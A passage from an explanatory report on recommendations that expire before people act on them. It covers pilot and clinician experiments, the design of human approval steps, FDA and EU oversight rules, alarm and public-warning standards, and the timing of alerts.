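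In the Hamburg case, the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The researchers based the case on a real event in which so many other flights diverted to Hanover that it ran out of space. The system didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

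| Display | Over-reliant pilots (Hamburg) | Time saved compared with the basic display (engine failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 85 s (p = 0.066) |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 99 s (p = 0.025) |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 s (p = 0.006) |

The increase from one pilot to six is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.02). The increases for the other two displays are not, and groups of eight are too small to rank the three AI displays. The display that gave only hints could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red, and many pilots found the color hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

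Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the advice and worked out their own options. This fits the researchers' explanation that a recommendation makes people start from the answer and look for objections, while people who start from the situation are more likely to think of something missing from the display.

#### Decision times under pressure

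In the heart attack case, the most urgent one, pilots with the combined display decided 82 s faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073, 95% confidence interval from 6 s slower to 170 s faster). No other difference between groups was close to significant. Pilots with the basic display were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only hints, because under time pressure most people checked just the nearest airport and didn't need AI for that. In the Hamburg case, which was not urgent, the display made no significant difference to decision time.

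Zhang and colleagues attribute the 82 s to the pilots' earlier preparation. Many in the combined group had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without that preparation had to check it first. If this explanation is right, operators need extra time to verify unexpected advice, and a delay of 82 s would be longer than the whole validity window on the runway.

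The pilots' own plans expired too. Those who prepared during the climb from Geneva then spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine. By the time they turned to choosing an airport, the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess their options. In the Hamburg case, pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, and those plans didn't fit an airport closure.

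The timing started when the pilot opened the display or switched it to emergency mode, so it leaves out both the preparation and the minutes spent on the engine. The pilots also didn't have to fly to the airport they chose. Each level of urgency came with a different problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the problem. The later trauma experiment found no change in decision times, so AI support won't necessarily speed up decisions.

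### False alarms and slower responses

People learn that they can't always rely on a system's output when they respond to a false alarm and find that the action wasn't needed, or when they act on expired advice and find that the advice was wrong. Research on false alarms is therefore a reasonable substitute where research on expired advice is missing.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had participants work on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability went off. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. This strategy works badly when true and false alarms look alike. If 50 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers half of them at random, that person misses about 25 true alarms.

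In a field study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

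The difference is probably because controllers can check an alert against the traffic on their own screens, whereas the laboratory participants had little to judge by besides the alarm. When people can check quickly, false alarms may do limited harm to their response to real ones. Checking is often harder for hospital staff, who may have to visit the patient to assess a sepsis alert. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (2020) describes nurses eventually tiring of sepsis alerts that interrupt them about patients who are clearly not at risk, but it doesn't measure how much slower their responses become.

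There is also some evidence that visible flaws slow people down even without alarms. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarizes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications using AI. Those whose AI was clearly imperfect spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with better AI moved faster and delegated more. The extra checking helped the recruiters because a job application does not expire in a few minutes. The same caution with the runway advice would use up part of the 65 s.

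### When a system changes its own advice

A revised recommendation can mean that the situation changed, that the original advice was wrong, or that the system is unstable and might change its advice again. If the screen shows only the new advice, operators can't tell which, so one might see the system as competent and another might see it as unreliable.

Direct evidence is scarce. The radar study of TCAS recorded how pilots flew after the advice changed, but it didn't measure their trust. A designer would need an experiment in which operators follow advice under time pressure, the system withdraws some of it for good reasons, and researchers record how quickly the operators respond to the next recommendation.

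The nearest comparison is weather forecasting. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) showed people successive forecasts of the same event. Changes in the forecast lowered trust, but inaccurate forecasts lowered it more. This suggests that people trust a system less when it revises its advice, but that concealing a change to seem consistent would lose more trust when the advice failed. However, a forecast isn't a recommendation to act, and no participant was halfway through an action when the forecast changed.

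The comparison also assumes that the revisions are improvements. In the decision ledger experiments, the weaker language models abandoned many decisions they should have kept. An operator who learned to distrust revisions from such a system would be right.

### Which links researchers have measured

The evidence covers parts of the cycle between late responses and low trust, but no study has examined the whole cycle using advice that expires.

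| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A late response makes advice expire | Follows from the definition. Shraga and colleagues measured it in simulators with fixed delays |
| Expired advice looks like machine error | Inferred from what the operator can see |
| Errors and revisions lower trust | Measured for weather forecasts |
| Lower trust slows the next response | Partly measured. Recruiters with flawed AI took longer, but controllers with many false alerts did not |
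| High trust makes people miss bad advice | Partly measured. People often followed wrong predictions, but the nursing, mammogram and pilot results don't isolate trust as the cause |

The inferred link would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show operators a failed recommendation, with or without the time of the last observation, and ask them why it failed. If operators who see the time blame the delay and the others blame the software, then showing the time can weaken the cycle without making the software more accurate.

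### Does human approval protect against expiry?

Organizations often require a person to approve each action, assuming that person will catch mistakes. Approvers can catch advice that was wrong from the start if they have information the system lacks. Expired advice is harder to catch because it was right for the data it was based on.

Suppose the controller's screen shows only the original data, with the aircraft 120 s away and the runway clear. On Monday nothing else happens, and approval is right. On Tuesday a second vehicle drives onto the runway after 20 s, which makes approval wrong. Because the screen is identical on both days, even an expert who studies it carefully has no reason to decide differently.

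What the controller can detect depends on what else the screen shows:

| Information on the screen | The vehicle would start at 80 s | The aircraft speeds up and the vehicle would start at 59 s | A second vehicle enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Original data and their age | Detectable | Missed | Missed |
| Current arrival estimate | Detectable | Detectable | Missed |
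| Current estimate and view of the runway | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |

The approval step also takes the controller 17 s. At 0.002 changes per second, there is a 3.3% chance that an event invalidates the advice in that time. If the screen still shows the original data, the controller will not catch any of these cases, so requiring approval adds about three expired recommendations per hundred without preventing any.

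Some pilots in the Hamburg case said they would ask air traffic control about Hanover, and the researchers, playing the controllers, told them that the airport was already filling up. A source of current information outside the display protected these pilots. More broadly, In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people working with a highly reliable AI often do worse than the AI alone, so adding a person doesn't guarantee a safer result.

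#### Measuring whether approval is real

In their September 2026 working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose a way to check whether approvers really review what they approve. The draft describes how banks could document the limits of AI agents that carry out tasks such as processing loans. It sorts the agents by how much they do alone. At one level, a person approves every important action. At the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

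A bank can't claim the stricter level just because its software has an approval button. Hsu and colleagues want the approval log to show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank has to classify the agent at the more autonomous level. They suggest recording:

- the distribution of times from proposal to approval
- the share of proposals that reviewers edit
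- the share that reviewers reject
- whether the screen names the exact account or record that the action will affect

These figures are hard to interpret alone, because a rejection rate of 0.5% could mean that the reviewers approve almost anything or that the agent is nearly always right. The draft therefore also proposes a test for *habituation*, which is when people stop paying attention to something they see constantly. The bank occasionally inserts a harmless but clearly incorrect proposal and records whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer approves it, the software blocks the action.

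Suppose reviewers catch 2 of 20 inserted proposals. The catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. That range is wide, but it still shows that most bad proposals get through. The draft proposes these measures but reports no results, so nobody yet knows how well they work in a bank.

To test for expiry, a bank should also insert proposals that were correct when the agent made them but that a later event has made wrong, such as the insurance claim that rose from $4,800 to $7,200 before payment. An action with the wrong account number, by contrast, is wrong as soon as it appears, and an attentive reviewer can catch it from the screen. If reviewers catch the wrong account numbers but miss the outdated claims, the problem is probably the information on the screen and not their attention. Tests of runway operations should be run in a simulator.

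Approval time is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because a longer time may show careful review but also makes the advice older. A controller who takes 45 s to approve a crossing looks careful in the log, but the vehicle then starts at 67 s (6 s before the advice appears, 5 s to notice it, 45 s to consider it and 11 s to carry it out), which is 2 s too late. Evaluators should therefore report approval time alongside the time left in the validity window, and shouldn't reward slow approval for its own sake.

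### How regulators treat time-critical advice

US law exempts clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria twice in January 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the 6 January version replaced the one from 2022. A 29 January version then replaced the 6 January one. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but it describes the agency's current thinking and isn't legally binding.

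According to the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons behind the advice. It therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption. The examples show where the FDA draws the line:

| Outside the focus of FDA oversight | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
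| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The left-hand column holds only if the software meets the other conditions, including a clinician's review of the output.

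The January revision also changed the FDA's reasoning. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language that disqualified time-critical software under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgment or replaces it. Time pressure now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, because it affects review.

This is a sensible response to automation bias, but it doesn't address expiry. A clinician with plenty of time can study the algorithm, the inputs and the supporting trials, accept all of them, and still act on a potassium result that is no longer current. The guidance asks developers to tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, but an outdated result may be none of these, since it was present, intact and normal when the laboratory reported it.

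Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. Their criticism of this omission is fair, because it is much easier to make people aware of a bias than to show that they can resist it.

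Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it shortly beforehand. A separate National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

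The article sets no maximum age for data and no maximum time between an approval and the action. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether oversight is effective if the overseer has a stop button but sees only the data the system used for its recommendation.

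## Alerts that show timing, expiry and withdrawal

An alert can show a controller that a recommendation has expired, but the controller may not have the time or attention to read it. The designer therefore has to decide what to put on the screen and when to draw attention to it.

### What the alert has to convey

Suppose the observation in the runway example took place at 10:00:00, so the controller has until 10:00:54 to give the order. At 10:00:20, a new estimate brings the aircraft's arrival forward by 15 s, as in the earlier case of the faster aircraft. The deadline moves to 10:00:39, and the time left to approve drops from 34 s to 19 s. The display could change like this:

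| Line on the display | Just before the change | Just after the change | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Vehicle 3: cross the runway | Vehicle 3: cross the runway | Vehicle 3: hold at the stop line |
| Approve by | 10:00:54 (34 s left) | 10:00:39 (19 s left, was 34 s) | Expired at 10:00:39 |
| Aircraft arrives in | 100 s | 85 s | 66 s |
| Age of position data | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
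| Void if | Another vehicle enters the runway | Another vehicle enters the runway | – |
| Message | 1 | 2, replaces 1 | 3, withdraws 2 |

The deadline shown is the latest time the controller can give the order. It already allows 11 s for the radio call and the driver's reaction, so nobody has to subtract that time. It also helps to show the deadline as a clock time beside the seconds left, because "19 s" is out of date by the time one controller repeats it to another.

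If the position reports stop, the arrival estimate may keep counting down normally, but the age climbs to 10 s and then 20 s. The "void if" line covers events that the clock can't represent, and it should list those the controller might notice before the sensors detect them.

Message numbers matter because messages can arrive out of order. If message 1 arrived after message 2 and the display accepted it, the deadline would revert to 10:00:54. The slow program in the Amazon outage similarly overwrote a new plan with an old one.

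These lines help only until the controller gives the order. After that, the driver has to know about a withdrawal but can't see the controller's screen.

### Countdown, margin, status change or removal

A designer can show in several ways that a recommendation is about to expire. The experiments on alerts in drone monitoring, task guidance and hospitals did not compare these formats, so the case for each rests mainly on existing practice and reasoning from examples.

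| Format | What supports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: "19 s left to approve" | It gives the deadline directly, with no arithmetic | It makes an estimate look exact, and it keeps running smoothly when something else has voided the advice |
| Margin: "aircraft 85 s away, 66 s needed" | It shows why the advice will expire and how fast the margin is shrinking | It covers one threat only, and the controller has to convert it into a decision |
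| Status change: "valid" becomes "expired" | Alarm systems and public warnings already use explicit states | It gives no notice beforehand, and "valid" may stay on the screen if monitoring fails |
| Removal from the screen | It keeps anyone from reading and following old advice | The controller may not notice, or may not know whether the advice expired or the display failed |

A countdown looks more precise than it is when its window comes from a probability. In the earlier calculation, advice that unpredictable events could invalidate had a 90% chance of lasting 53 s. A timer that reaches zero at 53 s makes the advice look safe until then, even though it had a 10% chance of failing sooner.

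A margin display works better for the change at 20 s, because the controller sees the aircraft's arrival time drop from 100 s to 85 s and knows why the deadline moved. However, the controller has to remember that 66 s is the limit. Showing both numbers solves this but gives the controller more to read.

Removal works best for advice nobody has read. A controller who has already read "cross the runway" can act on it from memory after it disappears. Airbus aircraft never show late text messages from controllers, while Boeing aircraft show them marked as late. Once someone has opened a piece of advice, marking it "expired" and giving a reason seems safer than removing it.

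A combined display could count down while the advice is valid, flag any sudden change in the deadline, and replace the recommended action with the fallback when the advice expires. TCAS similarly marks the end of its advice by announcing "Clear of conflict" instead of going silent.

### Alarms in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long needed to tell operators how soon to act. Two closely related standards cover their alarms: the International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA-18.2, 2016), and the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022). According to ISA, each committee used the other's edition as the starting point for its own revision.

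Both standards define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, stresses that information meant for an engineer or manager is not an alarm. A notice that unread advice has expired requires no action from the operator, so by this definition it is not an alarm and belongs on a status display.

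The *allowable response time* is the longest an operator can take after an alarm and still prevent the consequence. For the tank in the earlier example:

allowable response time = (limit − alarm level) / rate of rise − time for the action to work

An alarm at 52 cm gave the operator 20 s when the level was rising by 2 cm per second. If the level rises by 3 cm per second, the same alarm gives only (100 − 52) / 3 − 4 = 12 s. A display that always shows 20 s would then overstate the time available by 8 s. The runway advice appears 6 s after the observation, so the original estimate leaves 54 − 6 = 48 s.

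The term *stale alarm* can confuse people from computing, who may take it to mean that the data are old. Plant engineers usually call an alarm stale when it has stayed active for a long time, often more than 24 hours, regardless of the age of the measurements. If a pump is out of service for a month, its low-flow alarm can stay active throughout, even though the latest reading is only a second old. A label such as "data 40 s old" avoids the ambiguity.

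IEC 62682 also distinguishes an alarm that the operator has acknowledged from one that has returned to normal. Acknowledging a recommendation likewise needs to be separate from approving it. If one button does both, a controller who only means to silence the alert may authorize the crossing.

The standard's alarm settings include deadbands and delays, which keep an alarm from flickering. With a *deadband*, an alarm that starts at 52 cm might stop only when the level falls below 49 cm, so ripples around 52 cm don't set it off repeatedly. Runway advice could also flicker when the arrival estimate fluctuates. When the advice stops being valid, the system should withdraw it at once, because a 3 s delay would use up part of the 19 s, but it could wait 3 s before marking the advice valid again.

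### Public warnings and their withdrawal

Unlike a plant alarm, which goes to one control room, a public warning may travel through phones, sirens, broadcasters and road signs, and each has to recognize a later change. The *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (CAP), published by the standards body OASIS in 2010, defines a common message format for this. The table applies CAP's time fields to an invented flood warning.

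| Field | Meaning | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|
| sent | When the sender issued the message | 14:00 |
| effective | When the information takes effect; the same as "sent" if left out | 14:00 |
| onset | When the event should begin | 18:00 |
| expires | When the information lapses | 17:00 |

This warning expires at 17:00, an hour before the flood begins, because the forecasters expect to have a better estimate by then. The "expires" field shows how long the information is valid, not how long the flood will last. An app that showed "flood warning until 17:00" would give readers the dangerous impression that the flood would be over by then.

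The "expires" field in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is optional. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient can decide when the message lapses, so a phone app might drop a flood warning after an hour while a road sign shows it all day. CAP also has no standard field for the time of the measurement behind a warning, such as a river level. A sender can add one as a custom parameter, but other systems may ignore it.

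A sender can replace a warning with an "Update" message or withdraw it with a "Cancel" message. Either one identifies the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time sent. In OASIS's example of a false alarm, telephone systems that are still dialing would stop, broadcasters would transmit the cancellation, and highway signs would return to their normal state. But a driver who passed the sign a minute earlier wouldn't learn of the cancellation from the reset, because removing a warning doesn't inform people who have already seen it.

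A cancellation can also leave people unsure whether the warning was a mistake or the danger has passed. An unresolved proposal in OASIS's issue tracker would define "Cancel" as retracting a false alarm. In *Event changes or expiration*, Google's guidance for organizations that supply alerts, the first choice for ending an alert is a preset expiry time, the second is an update marked "All Clear", and the last is cancellation.

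The distinction applies to decision support too. The advice to cross the runway was right when the system gave it, but labelling it "cancelled" might suggest it was wrong. "Expired: aircraft arriving 15 s earlier" shows the controller that the situation changed, while "withdrawn: position sensor faulty" gives the controller reason to doubt other advice based on the same sensor.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Within minutes the agency cancelled it, which stopped systems from sending it again but did not notify the people who had already received it. A correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning. Federal investigators found that the agency had no procedure or prepared message for correcting a false alert. A decision-support system can avoid this by preparing the withdrawal along with the recommendation.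 When it recommends that vehicle 3 cross, it should already have the message "vehicle 3, hold position" prepared for whoever must receive it, the controller or the driver.

### Shortening alerts to what the listener lacks

Spoken alerts take time, and a long one can delay the next. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether an assistant can leave out what the listener already knows. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four drones, and clicked on any that crossed a critical limit. Each scene lasted about 17 s and contained three or four problems. The problems weren't marked by color or flashing, so participants had to read the numbers or listen to the assistant.

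Before each scene, a briefing described either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. One group's assistant then announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. When it ran out of speaking time, it only beeped. The other group's assistant planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered. It chose which problems to mention and when, and could shorten an alert to "battery low" if the listener already expected trouble with drone 3.

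The planner builds on a model of conversation, the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker weighs how well the listener will understand a message against the effort of saying it. A simple version is:

score = log(probability that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of the message

Suppose a briefed listener would take "battery low" to mean drone 3 with a probability of 0.85, and each second of speech lowers an alert's score by 0.3. The short alert lasts 1.7 s and scores ln(0.85) − 0.51 = −0.67. The full alert, which names the drone, lasts 2.8 s and scores 0 − 0.84 = −0.84, so the short one is better. An unbriefed listener would consider all four drones equally likely, which lowers the short alert's score to ln(0.25) − 0.51 = −1.90, so the assistant should name the drone. The planner makes this comparison over a whole sequence of alerts, because a long alert now may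 leave too little time for a later one.

| Result | Full alerts | Planned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a detailed briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems caught after a sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Late problems that the assistant announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The gain after a detailed briefing was not statistically significant. After a sparse one, participants with planned alerts also responded about 0.55 s sooner.

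Shortening probably explains only part of this. Across the 20 scenes, the planner produced 49 messages and the assistant that worked through problems in order produced 40, in about the same speaking time. They differed more in which problems they announced. The planner covered 94% of those missing from the briefing, compared with 38% for the other assistant. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the selection, timing and wording together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of shorter alerts. A comparison with an assistant that used full sentences but put unexpected problems first would have been more informative.

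Participants understood the short alerts. They clicked on a correct number after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% of full alerts, and responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. But a short alert could refer to several problems, and a click on any one of them counted as correct. When an alert matched two problems, participants found both only 70% of the time.

The researchers also gave the planner an accurate account of what each participant had been told. A real assistant would have to estimate what a controller knows, because the controller may have forgotten a briefing or never read it. The alerts concerned present problems, and none withdrew earlier advice. A one-word "hold" is quick and clear when one vehicle is waiting at the runway, but if two are waiting, it might stop the wrong one. A withdrawal should therefore name the vehicle unless the system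 has strong evidence of which one the listener has in mind.

### How long guidance stays useful

The drone experiment fixed when problems began, but in most work, deciding when to speak takes judgment. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this timing in recordings of people guiding others through practical tasks, such as making coffee, while watching through a camera the learner wore.

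They labeled a remark *necessary* if the learner would otherwise make a mistake, get stuck or lack information, and *optional* if the learner would manage anyway. They also gave each remark an *intervention window*. For an answer, the window opens when the learner stops speaking. For unprompted guidance, it opens at the first sign of a need, and the best moment comes when there is enough evidence to be sure. Both windows close when the remark is no longer useful.

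The same event, such as a completed step, could call for different responses. In one set of recordings, learners had the recipe and mostly worked alone, so only 13% of completed steps led to a necessary remark. In the other, learners depended on the instructor for each step, and the figure was 66%. An assistant that spoke after every completed step would interrupt the first group unnecessarily most of the time.

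To grade unprompted guidance, the researchers use a score that reaches 1 at the best moment:

before the best moment: score = 1 − 0.7 × E²

after it: score = √cos(90° × L)

E is how long before the best moment the remark comes, as a share of the time between the first sign and the best moment. L is how long after the best moment it comes, as a share of the time between the best moment and the end of the window. If the first sign appears at 6 s, the best moment is at 10 s, when the evidence is sufficient, and the window closes at 18 s, a remark scores 0.83 at 8 s, 0.84 at 14 s and 0.44 at 17 s.

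To check the windows, three raters judged 79 remarks, each placed at six different moments. The windows agreed with the ratings better than a fixed window from 6 s before the instructor's actual remark to 3 s after it. The agreement score, which averages performance on good and bad moments, was 0.79 compared with 0.71. Nearly all the gain came from answers to learners, partly because the fixed window let the assistant talk over them. For unprompted guidance, the kind closest to an expiry alert, the scores were 0.78 and 0.77, a difference that could easily be chance. All three raters co-wrote the paper, so people who had not designed the windows might agree with them less.

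The validity window has to close early enough for the person to respond. In runway operations, a controller needs 17 s to notice a message and consider it. A new recommendation that appears 1 s before the approval deadline is still valid but too late to use, and a smooth curve like this one would still assign it some value.

### Alerts at the wrong point in clinical work

Hospital alerts often allow plenty of time for a response but interrupt clinicians at the wrong moment. Reisler, Dykes and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls*, evaluated an alert for patients aged 65 or older who were at high risk of falling. It appeared when a clinician opened the visit record, and the clinician had to respond before continuing. The clinician could arrange balance exercises, record that the patient was already doing them, mark the patient as unsuitable, defer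 the alert or cancel it.

Clinicians cancelled or deferred the alert for 3,538 of 5,458 patients (65%). Another 5% were unsuitable, and the remaining 30% were already exercising or received a referral. Some clinicians open the record before the visit, when they can't yet discuss exercise with the patient, and others open it at the start of the visit, when the patient may have a more pressing problem. Reisler and colleagues suggest showing the alert early but letting the clinician act on it later, for example when ordering treatment.

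That explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that saw the alert at another time. Clinicians' responses also varied widely, and differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation.

For their small study, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff prescribe on three cardiac wards in a London hospital. Prescribers overrode 80% of 56 alerts during ward rounds and 51% of 63 at other times. The difference was largest for a reminder to assess the risk of blood clots, which they overrode 14 times out of 15 on rounds and 6 out of 19 at other times. Doctors explained that the round moved to the next patient before they could finish the assessment, so they did it in the afternoon.

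The researchers did not randomly assign the timing, and the two settings differed in other ways. But the interviews show how an interruption can cause a new error. The reminder appeared for every medicine until the doctor completed the assessment or chose an override. One doctor forgot to select the override for a potassium prescription and did not realize it had not gone through until a colleague asked about it.

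Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems*, summarized 58 principles from nine publications and matched them with known design flaws. They added two of their own so that every flaw had a matching principle. Several of the 60 bear directly on timing and expiry:

- Show the alert at the point in the work when the clinician is making the decision.
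- Interrupt only for severe risks, and show the rest less intrusively.
- Clear the alert when the clinician corrects the problem, without asking for a separate acknowledgment first.
- Let clinicians postpone an alert and call it up again.
- Let clinicians remove an alert that is outdated for a particular patient.

The 60 principles are "evidence-based" only in a narrow sense. Researchers mostly publish flaws, so Marcilly and colleagues could show what went wrong when systems broke the principles, but not that following them improves care. Fifteen of the principles matched no documented flaw. One documented flaw was an alert that took up to 15 s to appear, a delay that would only be irritating in a clinic but would use up most of the 19 s on the runway.

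When advice can expire, the system should offer only delays that leave enough time to decide. A doctor can reasonably put off a reminder about exercise for a month, but if a controller postpones the crossing alert for 30 s when 19 s remain, it comes back after the deadline.

### Interrupting, waiting and staying silent

Das and colleagues cite 1999 work by Horvitz and others on weighing the disruption of interrupting someone against the harm of delaying the message. In the runway case, that balance depends on what the controller is doing when the new estimate arrives at 20 s. A controller who has not yet noticed the advice needs the full 17 s, so the system must get their attention by 39 − 17 = 22 s.

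| What the controller is doing at 20 s | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't noticed the advice | Interrupt now | Deciding takes 17 s, and 19 s remain |
| Is considering the advice and will decide at 23 s | Change the deadline on the screen without a sound | The order will go out 16 s before the deadline |
| Is on a call with a pilot for another 10 s | Withdraw the advice without a sound and look for a later gap | A decision would come at 47 s, and the vehicle can wait |
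| Gave the order at 15 s | Stay silent | The vehicle will start at 26 s, and the latest safe start is 50 s |

In the second row, an audible alert would do harm if it made the controller start again, because the order would go out at 37 s instead of 23 s, leaving only 2 s to spare. In the third row, the answer changes if the vehicle is a fire engine responding to an emergency, because holding it could do harm.

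The system can seldom determine exactly what the controller is doing. It can detect that the radio is in use or that the controller has opened the advice, but not whether someone looking at the screen is thinking about the crossing. When the controller's activity is unclear, the system should compare the harm from a missed message with the harm from an unnecessary one.

For a withdrawal, the comparison is:

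net value of interrupting = chance that the person would otherwise act on the expired advice × harm prevented − cost of the interruption

Suppose acting on expired advice does 100 points of harm and an interruption does 2. If the controller has read the advice and has a 5% chance of following it late, an audible withdrawal prevents an expected 5 points of harm and causes 2, a net benefit of 3. If the controller never opened the advice, the chance may be 1%, so an audible withdrawal would do 1 point more harm than it prevents, and a silent change of status would be better. The harm from interruptions also grows with repetition, since people who receive many needless alerts may stop paying attention to them.

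Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how easily software can make too many unprompted remarks. In the recordings where learners mostly worked alone, their assistant made 1.3 a minute, while a version that let a language model decide directly whether to speak made 14.8. The second version scored higher for giving necessary guidance on time, 0.12 compared with 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 62% of its unprompted remarks repeated earlier ones word for word, and only 2% were both appropriate and well timed. Human instructors scored 0.92 for timely unprompted guidance, far above both versions.

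Their assistant also rechecks guidance before sending it and drops any that is no longer needed. This is the easiest form of withdrawal because nobody has to read anything, but it is only possible before the person has seen the advice. On the runway, if a crossing becomes unsafe after the driver has the order but before the vehicle moves, the controller has to break into the radio traffic to cancel it, whatever that interrupts.
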